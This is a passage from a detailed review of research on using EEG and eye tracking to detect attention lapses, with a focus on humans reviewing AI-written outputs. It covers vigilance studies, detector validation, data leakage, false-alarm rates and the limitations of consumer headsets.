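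Somon and colleagues could test this explanation by comparing baseline power at the beginning and end of their sessions. If it did not rise, other differences between the studies would matter more. Their participants had frequent breaks, and alpha dropped sharply after each break in the experiment by Kopčanová and colleagues. Somon's participants also had to make a decision every half-minute, whereas the drivers could let most of the parked cars pass without responding. The electrode sites differed too, and Somon and colleagues examined only the lower part of the alpha band.

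For reviewers, event-related power has the same timing problem as the P300, because a review system can reliably record only when an item appears on the screen. Ongoing power avoids that problem but drifts over the day for reasons that may be unrelated to missed errors.

### Signs that come seconds before a lapse

A trend over an hour can't show a supervisor which items a reviewer failed to process. Some laboratory studies have instead looked for changes just before a lapse. Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues (2026) review these studies in *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* because airlines may come to rely on a single pilot who mostly supervises automation, with no colleague to notice if their attention fails.

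In one study, alpha power over the right parietal area rose up to 20 seconds before people made an error. In another, which used Mackworth's clock, alpha rose about ten seconds before people missed a double jump, and the P300 was smaller for events in the last five seconds before the lapse. These results are more useful than a slow rise in alpha over an hour because they compare moments when people failed with moments when they succeeded.

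A newer method makes part of the screen flicker at a fixed rate. The brain's visual areas respond at the same rate, and more strongly when the person attends to that part. Ladouce and colleagues used a faint 14 Hz flicker in a 45-minute version of Mackworth's clock task. The response weakened before lapses and, unlike alpha and theta, did not drift with time on task. Hamann and colleagues propose making cockpit instruments flicker at different rates to find out which ones a pilot is attending to. A review screen could likewise make an AI-written summary and its source document flicker at different rates. A strong response to the summary's flicker would show that the reviewer was attending to the summary, but not that they had understood it or noticed a wrong dose in it.

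A sign that appears 10 or 20 seconds before a lapse suits pilots better than reviewers. At 96 seconds per item, the sign would often appear during the same item as the lapse, and the reviewer could still go back and reread. But nobody knows whether lapses in reading build up as they do when people watch a clock, and Hamann and colleagues warn against applying results from simple laboratory tasks to a new setting without testing them there.

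Hamann and colleagues are cautious about EEG in general, because the signs of fatigue it detects can have other causes and artefacts increase as people tire. Most studies report group averages and process the recordings afterwards. The reviewers conclude that, despite decades of research, no pilot-monitoring system of this kind is in operational use, but they think the problem can be solved in stages, beginning with training on the ground.

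### Programming with and without ChatGPT

Studies of people who work with AI have mostly tested whether AI changes how hard people think, rather than how vigilant they are. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 computer science students in Italy and Denmark on two 20-minute programming tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. Half used ChatGPT in the first task. The researchers expected the main EEG measure, a load index calculated as the ratio of theta to alpha activity (θ/α), to be lower with AI.

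It was lower with AI, but only in the first task (β = −1.11). The statistical model allowed the effect of AI to differ between the two tasks, so this coefficient is not an average over both. A separate analysis of the second task found a difference of 0.15 in the other direction, which is compatible with no effect.

The model's coefficients also give an estimate for each group in each task. The figures below are relative to working without AI in the first task:

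| Group | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Started without ChatGPT | 0 (without) | −0.87 (with) |
| Started with ChatGPT | −1.11 (with) | −1.03 (without) |

The ratio hardly changed when people who started with ChatGPT lost it. It fell when people who started without ChatGPT got it, but by then they had also grown used to the experiment. Only the value for people doing their first task unaided stands out. AI may reduce mental load when a situation is new, or the two groups may have differed from the start, since the comparison within the first task is between different people. The estimates are too uncertain to tell which explanation is right, or even to establish that the effect of AI differed between the tasks (the difference was 1.27, with a standard error of 0.79).

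The effect was also small compared with the other variation in θ/α. AI use, task order and their interaction explained about 2% of the variance across both tasks, and AI use alone explained about 4% in the first task. Adding stable differences between people raised these figures to 24% and 42%. A single θ/α reading would therefore reflect differences between people more than whether someone was using ChatGPT.

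The statistical significance is also somewhat uncertain. The analysis used one-minute windows that overlapped by 80%, so each stretch of EEG was counted about five times. The model accounted for lasting differences between people but not for this overlap, which can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

The two universities used different EEG equipment. The 34 students in Italy wore the Neurosity Crown, a wireless consumer headset with eight channels, and the 26 in Denmark wore a research-grade system with 64 channels and dry electrodes. For frontal theta, the Crown had two sites on the sides of the forehead (F5 and F6), while the larger system had 15, including Fz. Parietal alpha came from four sites in Italy and nine in Denmark, with none in common, so θ/α was not quite the same measure in the two places. Because each person wore only one device, the difference in equipment can't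 create an effect of AI within a person. But the main analysis pooled the two groups, so it doesn't show whether the effect would appear in the Crown data alone.

Even if the difference is real, a lower θ/α may not mean that programmers paid less attention to the AI's output. Burelli and colleagues interpret it as reduced engagement when programmers hand some of the work to the AI. But someone who asks ChatGPT for a function, reads the answer and pastes it in has less to hold in memory than someone who writes the function from scratch, so we would expect a lower load index even if they read the answer with full attention. Burelli and colleagues also cite a study in which programmers spent about 22% of their time verifying AI suggestions. At that rate, checking would take about four and a half minutes of a 20-minute task, so an average over the whole task would mostly reflect other activities.

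The researchers scored the students' finished programs, and θ/α did not reliably distinguish students with high scores from those with low scores in either condition. They did not measure lapses in checking, which would have required knowing which errors ChatGPT made, when each student read them and which ones the student missed.

In the middle of the task, students who blinked more tended to score lower when they had ChatGPT and higher when they didn't. Because so many comparisons were made, this pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds, a monitor trained to recognize good work in unaided programmers could misjudge people who work with AI.

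### Less connectivity when a chatbot helps write an essay

Burelli and colleagues based part of their prediction on a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no tool. According to Burelli and colleagues, EEG connectivity was lowest in people who used the language model and highest in those who had no tool, and the effects accumulated over repeated sessions.

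Writing an essay involves recalling facts, planning an argument and choosing words, and someone who gets a draft from a chatbot does less of each. A difference in brain activity between the two groups is therefore unsurprising, and could appear even if the chatbot users read every sentence critically. EEG connectivity is also easy to overestimate, and typing an essay and editing a draft involve different movements, which can produce different artefacts in the recording.

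The accumulation over sessions is more relevant to habituation, but it could also come from practice. To distinguish practice from fading scrutiny, researchers would need to measure the errors people miss, for example by counting the false statements left in their essays.

A test of understanding is a more direct way than EEG to check whether people understand less of what they produce with AI. Burelli and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI help with unfamiliar programming lowered later scores on a skills test by 17%. This could matter for review, because people who know less will overlook more errors however alert they are.

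### Caught and missed errors in AI-written sentences

One study recorded EEG while people looked for errors in AI-written text. It turned up in a brief search of a single preprint server in December 2026, so there may be others. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a picture for six seconds, followed by an AI-written sentence about it, one word every 750 milliseconds. Participants then decided whether the sentence matched the picture. They judged 120 sentences in about an hour, half of which contained a hallucination (a plausible but false statement by an AI model), and got 84% right.

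Zhu and colleagues showed people one word at a time, so they knew when each false word appeared. This solves the timing problem that makes event-related potentials hard to use in ordinary reading. They compared responses to false words that people caught, false words that people missed, and words in correct sentences. The N1, about 100 milliseconds after the word appeared, and a positive wave about 100 milliseconds later were both larger for caught errors than for missed errors or correct words.

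This is the most direct evidence so far that EEG can differ between missed and caught errors in AI output. Zhu and colleagues conclude that catching an error draws on attention very early. The N1 comes so soon after a word appears that it may partly reflect how attentive the person already was. If so, a weak N1 could indicate a lapse in attention. But the missed errors may also have been harder to spot. Someone who never noticed how many birds were in the picture would find the wrong number no more surprising than the right one, however closely they read the sentence.

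The comparison also rests on few missed errors. Participants recognised between 86% and 91% of the hallucinations, depending on the type, so each person missed about seven. An average of seven EEG responses is very noisy. Pooling 27 people compensates for this in a group average, but not when judging a single reviewer.

Zhu and colleagues then trained software to predict from the EEG whether a word or sentence contained a hallucination. It had some success, but it worked less well for the hallucinations that people missed. This weakness matters because reviewers can already reject the errors they notice, so a detector would be useful mainly for the ones they miss.

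The study provides little evidence about vigilance. Its research questions are about differences between kinds of words, not between the beginning and end of the session, and errors were as common as correct sentences. Participants had to remember the picture and could not look back at it or at earlier words, whereas a reviewer can reread a summary and check it against the source.

### An experiment with real review work

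To find out whether EEG can show when review is failing, researchers would need to combine AI outputs like those Zhu and colleagues used, long sessions like those of Scanlon and colleagues, and errors rare enough that people stop expecting them. The experiment below would do this with simulated work, so that no planted error could reach a patient or customer.

Suppose 40 people who already do this kind of review each work four shifts of 300 items. They set their own pace within a daily quota and can consult the source documents. The researchers plant errors of known difficulty, and a random draw decides which errors come early and which come late. The error rate is the hardest choice. The table assumes that reviewers miss 30% of the errors at any rate, although they would probably miss fewer if errors were common:

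| Error rate | Errors per reviewer | Missed per reviewer | Errors in the first third of all shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24 | 7 | 320 |
| 5% | 60 | 18 | 800 |
| 40% | 480 | 144 | 6,400 |

A rate of 2% would be enough to show whether detection falls during a shift. If reviewers caught 75% of errors in the first third and 65% in the last, the drop would be nearly three times its standard error, or somewhat less after allowing for differences between reviewers. But seven missed errors per person are too few to show what an individual's lapses look like. A rate of 5% is a reasonable compromise, and a smaller group could work at 2% to check that the results still hold.

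Reviewers would wear a research-grade cap, and an eye tracker would record when their gaze first reached each error. The EEG from the 20 seconds before that moment matters most. The brain responds when a person notices an error, as it did in the experiments with the automated pilot and the AI-written sentences, so a later recording would partly measure the detection it is supposed to predict. The eye tracker would also identify errors that a reviewer never looked at, and for those the researchers could use the EEG recorded while the item was on the screen.

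The central analysis could take this form:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × time + c × difficulty + d × EEG

Here p is the probability of missing an error, and a is each reviewer's own tendency to miss errors. The EEG term is the current value of one index, chosen in advance, minus that reviewer's average. The formula includes time because alpha and misses could both rise over time without being linked. The researchers should test whether d differs from zero. If d were 0.5 for a typical fluctuation in alpha, a reviewer with a 30% chance of missing an error would have a 41% chance when alpha was that much higher, at the same hour and with an equally difficult error. The researchers should then test the formula on reviewers whose data were not used to fit it.

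Breaks could help to separate the effects of time from those of attention. If the researchers scheduled them at random, some reviewers would have just had a break while others had been reading for two hours without one. If a break lowered alpha but didn't change the number of misses, that would suggest that alpha reflects time at the screen more than a decline in how well people review.

The researchers should also count how often reviewers reject correct items. With 285 correct items per shift, they could estimate the false-alarm rate well and check whether reviewers became less able to detect errors or only more reluctant to flag them. After the last shift, they could show reviewers the errors they had missed and ask a specific question about each, such as whether the dose was right. Reviewers who still saw nothing wrong probably lacked the knowledge to catch the error. The researchers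 should analyze those misses separately, since no measure of attention could have predicted them.

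## How accurately can EEG tell when one person has stopped attending?

An EEG measure can differ clearly between attentive and inattentive minutes on average and still be of little use for judging a single minute. Suppose a reviewer is inattentive for 48 of the 480 minutes in a shift, and their alpha power is higher in those minutes by half a standard deviation (how much alpha typically varies from minute to minute). Averaging cancels most of that variation, so the difference between the two averages is about 3.3 times its standard error, which is strong evidence that alpha power and inattention are linked. But a monitor that classifies each minute with a cut-off halfway between the averages gets only 60% of each kind right, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

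To classify 80% of attentive periods and 80% of inattentive periods correctly, the EEG measure's averages for the two would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations apart. This distance is d′, the同 measure used earlier for an observer detecting a rare signal, applied here to the EEG monitor.

Group averages also hide differences between people. *DeltaGateNet* (Yip, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists large differences between people among the obstacles to using EEG in vehicles. An alarm based on alpha could work well for one reviewer and hardly at all for another. Researchers therefore usually train software to combine many measures, hoping these will separate the two states better than a single index.

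### How researchers build a detector

In *A Multimodal Approach to Estimating Vigilance Using EEG and Forehead EOG*, Zheng and Lu (2016) recorded 23 simulated drives of about two hours each. The road was mostly straight, most people drove soon after lunch, and no alarm sounded if they fell asleep. Other researchers still use these recordings, known as SEED-VIG, to compare detectors.

Zheng and Lu cut each drive into 885 windows of eight seconds. For each window they calculated features, the numbers that the software works from. Their EEG features measured the strength of the signal at each electrode in bands 2 Hz wide, from 1 to 50 Hz. With the 12 electrodes at the back of the head, that makes about 300 features per window. If the signal in a band follows a bell curve with variance σ², the feature is

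h = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

which is essentially the logarithm of band power. Taking the logarithm stops a few very strong windows from dominating the rest.

Each window also needs a label, the answer the software should learn to give. Zheng and Lu used the share of time the driver's eyes were closed, blinks included, which they measured with eye-tracking glasses. The software learns a rule that links the features to the labels, then applies it to windows it did not train on to test it. Zheng and Lu divided each drive into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

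The estimates from the back of the head correlated at 0.70 with measured eye closure. When Zheng and Lu sorted the windows into three levels, the EEG estimates correctly classified 65% of the awake windows, 88% of the tired ones and 72% of the drowsy ones, and seldom confused awake with drowsy. But the software was always trained on other parts of the same drive, some of them later than the part it was tested on. Doing the same at work would mean labelling four-fifths of a reviewer's shift to judge the remaining fifth.

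### What a model learns from each kind of label

Nobody can observe attention directly, so every label is a substitute. Even a perfect model would only reproduce the substitute.

Eye closure indicates drowsiness, so a reviewer who stares at the screen while thinking about something else would be labeled fully alert. A model can also score well just by detecting the alpha waves that increase when the eyes close. Zheng and Lu got a higher correlation (0.78) from forehead electrodes that picked up eye movements than from EEG, and they suggest this was because the labels also came from the eyes.

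Researchers also disagree about how much eye closure counts as drowsiness. *Psychophysiological models of hypovigilance detection* (Marois, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies of tools for detecting low vigilance. One study set the threshold for a drowsy driver at eyes closed 12% of the time. Another set it at 45% and treated anything below 24% as compatible with being attentive. Both studies also used other signs, but on eye closure alone, a driver whose eyes were closed 20% of the time would be drowsy in the first study and attentive in the second.

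Reaction time is closer to performance. Yip and colleagues also used recordings from 11 people in a driving simulator where the car drifted out of its lane at unpredictable moments. The three seconds before a drift counted as drowsy if the driver then took much longer than usual to correct it. A model trained on these labels learns to recognise when someone is slow to react, which is a matter of arousal vigilance. A reviewer could respond promptly to every new item and still miss the errors in it.

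With thought probes, researchers interrupt people to ask where their attention is. This is the most direct way to label mind wandering, since someone can daydream with open eyes and quick reactions. But it produces little data. A probe every ten minutes would give 48 labels in an eight-hour shift, and if the reviewer was inattentive 10% of the time, only about five would mark inattention. More frequent probes would break up the monotony that researchers want to study. People may not know when their thoughts began to drift, so researchers have to guess how many seconds of EEG before the probe to label as inattentive. People may also be reluctant to admit at work that their minds wandered.

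Another approach is to ask people about the task itself. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) paused a 24-minute flight simulation 12 times for each of 31 people and asked 18 yes-or-no questions at every pause. Some questions tested whether people had noticed something, such as whether a pump was on. Others tested whether they understood what it meant or could predict what would happen next. The researchers then tried to predict the scores from six sensors, including EEG and eye tracking.

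The models predicted 36% of the variation in total scores, 26% in scores for predicting what would happen next, 14% in scores for noticing and none in scores for understanding. The last result is discouraging for review, which depends heavily on understanding. But each category had only six questions, and someone who knows the answer to 70% of such questions would typically score 19 percentage points above or below that by chance. Noise in the scores may therefore explain part of the failure.

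Time on task is the easiest label to get, because it only requires a clock. Researchers can label the first half-hour attentive and the last half-hour inattentive. By the last half-hour, though, the electrode gel may have dried and the cap may have moved, and a model could separate the two periods almost perfectly from these changes alone. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) gives the same warning about any experiment that runs its conditions in long blocks, since a model can use slow drift in the recording to tell the conditions apart.

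One of the studies that Marois and colleagues reviewed labelled train drivers as drowsy if they were tested between 4 and 6 a.m. and alert if they were tested between 9 and 11 a.m. The drivers probably were sleepier at night, but a model trained on those labels could also have learned how the electrodes sat in each session. Breaks can help detect equipment effects like this, because a break should restore a reviewer's attention but won't restore dried gel. If a score keeps drifting in the same direction after a break, the cause is probably the equipment.

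### How test data leak into training

EEG windows recorded close together look alike, which *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) attributes to slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and the background state of the brain. If a model has trained on minutes 61 and 63 of a shift, both labelled inattentive, it can label minute 62 correctly just by matching it to its neighbours. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data gets into training and makes a model look better than it is.

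*k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy* (White and Power, 2023) shows how large the effect can be. White and Power recorded EEG from 15 people watching emotionally negative or neutral film clips, and cut each clip into 185 one-second windows. When they divided the windows at random between training and test, the model identified the type of clip correctly 90.9% of the time. They then swapped the labels of half the clips at random, so the labels were unrelated to emotion. Accuracy was still 92.1%, because the model was recognising individual clips. When they kept all the windows from a clip together, accuracy with the swapped labels fell to about chance level (50%) or slightly below.

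Keeping each trial's windows together can also make a model look less accurate than it is. In a second experiment, White and Power had 12 people read, listen or rest, using short trials in random order to estimate a model's true accuracy at telling these activities apart. For listening and resting, which are hard to distinguish, dividing windows from one-minute trials at random overestimated accuracy by about 8 to 12 points in nearly every analysis. Keeping the trials whole underestimated it by about 6 to 11 points in most analyses. White and Power still consider whole trials closer to how a monitor would work in practice.

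Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, tested the same data in four ways. The recordings came from 74 people doing easier and harder versions of the N-back memory task, so they concern mental workload and not vigilance. These are the results for the type of model that changed most:

| Test method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
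| Train on the first block of the experiment, test on later blocks | 65.9% |
| Train on two blocks, test on the remaining one | 69.8% |
| Divide the recording into ten segments that cut across blocks | 81.8% |
| Shuffle all windows before dividing them | 85.2% |

The first method had less training data than the others, but this explains little of the gap, because doubling the training data in the second method made no clear difference. The score of the simplest type of model rose less, from 59.4% to 66.0%. The choice of test can therefore change which model appears to be best.

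Schroeder and colleagues found leakage even though their windows did not overlap. Many studies overlap their windows to get more training examples, which can put some of the same voltages in both the training and test sets. *CoupleFlow* (2026) measures the combined effect of both kinds of leakage on models that use EEG to identify which of two voices someone is listening to. Testing on windows from trials that also supplied training data raised accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points, while testing on new trials in which people heard familiar stories raised it by no more than 2 points.

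Readers often can't tell which kind of test a study used. Schroeder and colleagues cite a review in which 93% of studies named their testing method, but only 25% gave details of how they split the data.

### Accuracy on another day or in another person

A company could calibrate a monitor for each reviewer on Monday and use it on Tuesday, so the most relevant test uses data from a different day than the calibration. There is less evidence about accuracy on new days than about accuracy on new people. One dataset that Schroeder and colleagues analysed had three recording days, a week apart. Accuracy averaged 10.1 points higher when they used only the first day than when they used all three. Part of that difference comes from the order of the tasks, because each difficulty level was recorded in its own part of the day, so signal drift could help to identify the level.

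If the company doesn't want to calibrate the monitor for each reviewer, it needs a model that works on people whose data it wasn't trained on. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025), which compares more than 100,000 trained models, recommends keeping each person's data entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set unless there is a good reason to study people separately.

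Yip and colleagues' model sorted eye closure into three levels with 81.9% accuracy when it had trained on the same person and 55.6% when it had not. Guessing would be right a third of the time if the three levels were equally common, and more often if one level was more common than the others. When the labels came from reaction time and had only two levels, accuracy was 96.8% for people the model had trained on and 83.2% for new people. This drop is smaller, but the dataset had only 11 people. Leakage may have raised the higher figure in both comparisons, particularly for eye closure, where nearly everyone contributed a single drive.

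The best recent models are only modestly accurate on Zheng and Lu's recordings when tested on people they weren't trained on. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) reports typical errors of 0.26 to 0.32 for competing models, on a scale from 0 (eyes always open) to 1 (always closed). Always guessing the average of the test data would give an error of about 0.32. The best models therefore explain about a third of the variation in eye closure (an R² of 0.33), which *NeurDuo-EEG* describes as a strong result for this task. Zheng and Lu used a much older method and got an error of 0.13 when they trained and tested it on the same drive.

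Some of these models are foundation models, which researchers train on large collections of EEG and then adapt to a task. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), most of them had an R² near or below zero when estimating eye closure in new people without further training of the main model. A negative R² means guessing the average would have been more accurate.

Small differences between models mean little because the usual test set has only four drives. One driver with unusually strong or weak alpha could change the ranking. *CSBrain* (2025) reports an R² 5.6 points higher than that of the best earlier foundation model, but it also tested on only four people and divided the recordings differently from *NeurDuo-EEG*.

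### What eye tracking adds

Eye tracking could help distinguish states that look alike in EEG. *Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring* (Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba et al., January 2026) reviewed 47 studies that recorded both signals. Theta power rose with both fatigue and mental workload, but the pupils became smaller with fatigue and larger with workload. Rapid eye movements became shorter as vigilance declined and longer as workload rose. Recording both signals might therefore help tell a tired reviewer from one who is concentrating on a hard item, although pupils also respond to brightness, which can change with each item on the screen.

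Of the 47 studies, 25 tried to classify people's states, and only nine of those compared the combination with the separate signals. These three dealt with vigilance or mind wandering:

| Study in the review | People | EEG | Eye tracking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, four levels of vigilance while driving | 60 | 83.0% | 75.8% | 88.8% |
| Farha and colleagues, two levels of vigilance in a colour-word task | 9 | 92.0% | 76.8% | 96.8% |
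| Asish and colleagues, distraction in virtual-reality lessons | 27 | 69.9% | 77.3% | 83.6% |

EEG was more accurate than eye tracking for vigilance but less accurate for distraction. Combining the two was more accurate than using either alone in all three, but not in every study of mental workload. In one workload study, eye tracking alone reached 90% accuracy and the combination reached 85%.

The models will probably be less accurate than this on a new reviewer. Rivas-Vidal and colleagues found that few studies tested their models on new people, and those that did usually reported lower accuracy. In a study of simulator pilots, for example, EEG accuracy in distinguishing three levels of workload fell from 67% to 55.6%. Seven studies used eye data to label the EEG or EEG to label the eye data, so their accuracy measures how well the two signals agree, not whether either tracks attention.

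Rivas-Vidal and colleagues rated the risk of bias as low in ten studies, moderate in 34 and serious in three. Many of these ratings reflect incomplete reporting; for example, 27 studies gave too little detail about missing data. If researchers discard the minutes when an electrode came loose or the eye tracker lost the pupil, the accuracy they report applies only to the remaining minutes, but a monitor used at work has to handle every minute.

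The review by Marois and colleagues, which covers studies up to November 2021, is more critical. Sixteen of its 21 studies built models to predict low vigilance. These 16 studies averaged about 21 people each, and nearly all concerned driving. None had a low risk of bias. Marois and colleagues give the share at high risk as 43.8% in one place, which would be seven studies, but list nine elsewhere. Common problems were small samples, unclear test sets and too little information about the analysis. They advise against using the published accuracies to compare systems because the labels and tests differ so much.

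### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms when inattention is uncommon. Suppose a monitor classifies each one-minute window of an eight-hour shift, and the reviewer is inattentive in 48 of the 480 windows (10%). If the monitor flags 80% of the inattentive windows (its sensitivity, meaning hit rate rather than d′) and leaves 80% of the attentive ones unflagged (its specificity), it raises about 38 true alarms and 86 false ones, so about 31% of its alarms are correct.

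The monitor raises an alarm about every four minutes. It classifies 80% of the windows correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would get 90% right, because the reviewer is attentive 90% of the time. The absence of an alarm is not very informative either, since it only raises the probability that the reviewer is attentive from 90% to 97%.

In general, if p is the share of inattentive windows,

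share of alarms that are right = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

The same monitor looks very different when inattention is more or less common:

| Inattentive windows | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 91 | 17% |
| 10% | 38 | 86 | 31% |
| 20% | 77 | 77 | 50% |
| 50% | 192 | 48 | 80% |

The last row resembles one version of Yip and colleagues' reaction-time data, in which half the windows were labeled drowsy. A monitor that seems reliable on such data could be wrong most of the time at work.

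A sensitivity and specificity of 80% are realistic, and perhaps optimistic. Rivas-Vidal and colleagues list a study by Chua and colleagues in which EEG detected lapses on the Psychomotor Vigilance Test with a sensitivity of 71–78% and a specificity of 76–84%. The 24 participants, all men, stayed awake for 40 hours, which should make lapses easier to detect than in a reviewer who slept normally. Farha and colleagues reached about 92% for both with EEG, but with only nine participants. At that level, if a reviewer were inattentive in 10% of windows, 57% of alarms would be correct.

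A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more inattention. If the monitor's scores for attentive and inattentive minutes follow bell curves of equal width, raising its specificity from 80% to 95% lowers its sensitivity to about 51%. It then raises about 25 true alarms and 22 false ones. Slightly more than half of the alarms are correct, but the monitor misses nearly half of the inattentive minutes.

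Another option is to sound the alarm only after several flagged windows in a row. Suppose the 48 inattentive minutes come in eight episodes of six minutes each, and the monitor's mistakes in different windows are independent. The table counts every minute in which the alarm is on, and leaves out the few alarms that straddle the start or end of an episode:

| Flagged windows needed | True alarm minutes | False alarm minutes | Alarm minutes that are right | Episodes detected | Average delay |
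|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 86 | 31% | Over 99% | 1.2 minutes |
| 2 in a row | 26 | 17 | 60% | 97% | 2.7 minutes |
| 3 in a row | 16 | 3 | 83% | 82% | 3.8 minutes |

If mistakes in different windows are independent, waiting for three windows removes nearly all the false alarms and still detects four episodes in five. That assumption is probably too optimistic, because a loose electrode or ten minutes of hard thinking could produce false flags one after another. If the 86 false flags came in runs of five minutes, there would be about 17 runs, and the three-window rule would sound a false alarm in every one.

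The rule also can't detect an episode shorter than three minutes, and a 20-second lapse may be too short to change even a single one-minute window. In a longer episode, a reviewer who spends 96 seconds on each item would typically approve or reject two items before the alarm sounded.

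## Where do consumer headsets fall short?

Most of the accuracy figures above come from laboratory equipment that a researcher fitted and checked. A reviewer of AI outputs would put on a consumer headset without help, wear it for hours and get a score from an app. The electrodes, amplifier, wireless link and vendor's software can each distort the signal used to calculate that score. For tracking attention over minutes, the electrodes' contact with the skin and position on the head matter most, and the number of samples per second matters much less.

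### Dry electrodes and hair

Laboratory electrodes usually have gel between the metal and the skin. Dry electrodes touch the skin directly, so their impedance (opposition to electric current) is higher and they pick up more noise. Mikhaylov, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of EEG Signal Spectral Characteristics Obtained with Consumer- and Research-Grade Devices*, kept impedance below 30 kilohms for a laboratory amplifier with gel electrodes, but allowed up to 300 kilohms for a dry headband and a pair of headphones made by the company PSBD. They couldn't measure the impedance of a third device, the Muse S headband, because its app shows a green light when the contact passes the app's check, instead of an impedance value.

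The Muse mostly avoids hair by placing flat electrodes on the forehead and behind the ears. The PSBD devices have spring-loaded pins that reach through the hair. *Resting-state EEG recorded with gel-based vs. consumer dry electrodes* (2024) says the pins make more stable contact, but that the pressure can be uncomfortable and may irritate the skin over long periods.

Noise makes real changes in brain activity look smaller. Suppose a reviewer's alpha power is 4 units and poor contact adds 4 units of noise in the same band, so the headset reads 8. If alpha rises by 36%, as it did over an hour in Scanlon and colleagues' driving experiment, the reading rises by only 18%, to 9.44. If slight sweating also improves the contact and halves the noise, the reading falls to 7.44, a 7% drop from the original 8, even though alpha has risen.

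### Which sites the headsets miss

The attention measures described earlier depend on particular electrode sites, most of them on the midline or at the back of the head.

LaRocco, Le and Paeng (2020), in *A Systemic Review of Available Low-Cost EEG Headsets Used for Drowsiness Detection*, list the electrode positions of the Muse, Emotiv's EPOC and NeuroSky's MindWave. The Neurosity Crown has eight channels, according to Keller (2026), in *Neurosity Crown Alternatives in 2026*, who runs the company that makes it. In the ChatGPT coding study, Burelli and colleagues used two of these channels for frontal theta and four for parietal alpha. The last row of the table is the Mindtooth Touch, a small research-grade system described in *A novel approach for the EEG-driven assessment of divided attention*. The five columns on the right count how many of the required sites each device covers:

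| Device | Recording sites | Frontal theta (Fz) | Load (Fz, Pz) | Engagement (Cz, Pz, P3, P4) | Fatigue (Pz, Oz) | Alpha (O1, O2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | AF7, AF8, TP9, TP10 | None | None | None | None | None |
| Emotiv EPOC X | AF3, AF4, F3, F4, F7, F8, FC5, FC6, T7, T8, P7, P8, O1, O2 | None | None | None | None | Both |
| Neurosity Crown | F5, F6, four parietal sites, two others | None | None | None | None | None |
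| NeuroSky MindWave | One on the forehead | None | None | None | None | None |
| PSBD Headphones | C3, C4, two by the ears | None | None | None | None | None |
| Mindtooth Touch | AF3, AF4, AF7, AF8, P3, P4, Pz | None | Pz | Pz, P3, P4 | Pz | None |

None of the five consumer devices has an electrode at any site that researchers originally used for the three indices. A higher price doesn't guarantee better coverage. LaRocco and colleagues list the EPOC at $799 and Emotiv's smaller Insight at $299, but only the Insight has an electrode at Pz.

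Voltages spread across the scalp, so neighbouring electrodes record some of the same activity. The EPOC X has electrodes at F3 and F4, on either side of Fz, which will pick up part of the frontal theta. But results from the original sites don't show that an index calculated from substitute sites works.

The Muse and the MindWave have the largest gap because they have no electrodes over the back of the head. Mikhaylov and colleagues found that closing the eyes did not significantly change alpha at the front of the head, whether recorded with the Muse or the laboratory amplifier. A better amplifier would not help a forehead device detect an effect that is weak or absent there.

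Forehead electrodes do pick up theta, but a few of them would struggle to separate the theta of effort from that of sleepiness.

### The effect of the reference electrode

Each channel records the voltage at its own electrode minus the voltage at the reference electrode, which on the Muse is at Fpz, in the middle of the forehead. Suppose a blink produces 100 microvolts at Fpz and 5 behind the left ear. The ear channel records 5 − 100 = −95 microvolts, nearly the whole blink, although its electrode is far from the eyes. The subtraction can also weaken the signal from frontal brain activity. A wave that measures 6 microvolts at AF7, on the left of the forehead, and 5 at Fpz is recorded as only 1 microvolt.

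Software can correct this by subtracting the average of the two ear channels from each forehead channel. For AF7:

(AF7 − Fpz) − ½[(TP9 − Fpz) + (TP10 − Fpz)] = AF7 − ½(TP9 + TP10)

Subtracting the ear channels from the forehead channels removes the original reference, Fpz (mid-forehead), and makes the ears the new reference. This correction requires raw voltages and good contact behind both ears. If the ear channels contain mostly noise, the subtraction adds that noise to the forehead channels.

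Mikhaylov and colleagues recorded with the laboratory amplifier, placing the reference electrode first on top of the head and then on the forehead. Theta power near the ears was higher with the forehead reference, mainly when people had their eyes open and could blink. They therefore advise measuring theta and slower activity in calm conditions with the eyes closed, which is impossible while reading.

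The EPOC+ can show alpha in a frontal channel even if the front of the brain produces little of it. *A Machine Learning Approach to the Detection of Pilot's Reaction* gives the headset's reference positions as P3 and P4, over the parietal lobes. The headset subtracts the reference signal from the frontal signal, so strong alpha under a reference electrode can appear in the frontal channel.

### Sampling rate and wireless delays

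A faster sampling rate would do little to improve a measure based on band power. A device has to take more than two samples per cycle to capture a wave. The EPOC+ takes 128 samples a second and has a useful range of 0.16 to 43 Hz, which covers theta, alpha and beta. The Mindtooth Touch, a research-grade system, takes only 125 samples a second.

Timing matters more for event-related potentials. Rani, Singh and Mishra (2025), in *Validation of Neuphony 8-channel EEG flex cap*, tested 25 people with a wireless cap and a 64-channel laboratory system. The P300 appeared slightly but consistently later with the wireless cap, which they think was likely due to Bluetooth transmission. *Evaluating portable EEG*, a comparison in 19 people, found that the N170 (a response to faces), N200 and P300 appeared earlier with Emotiv's EPOC Flex than with the research systems. Because timing errors differ between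 devices, researchers have to measure them for each one.

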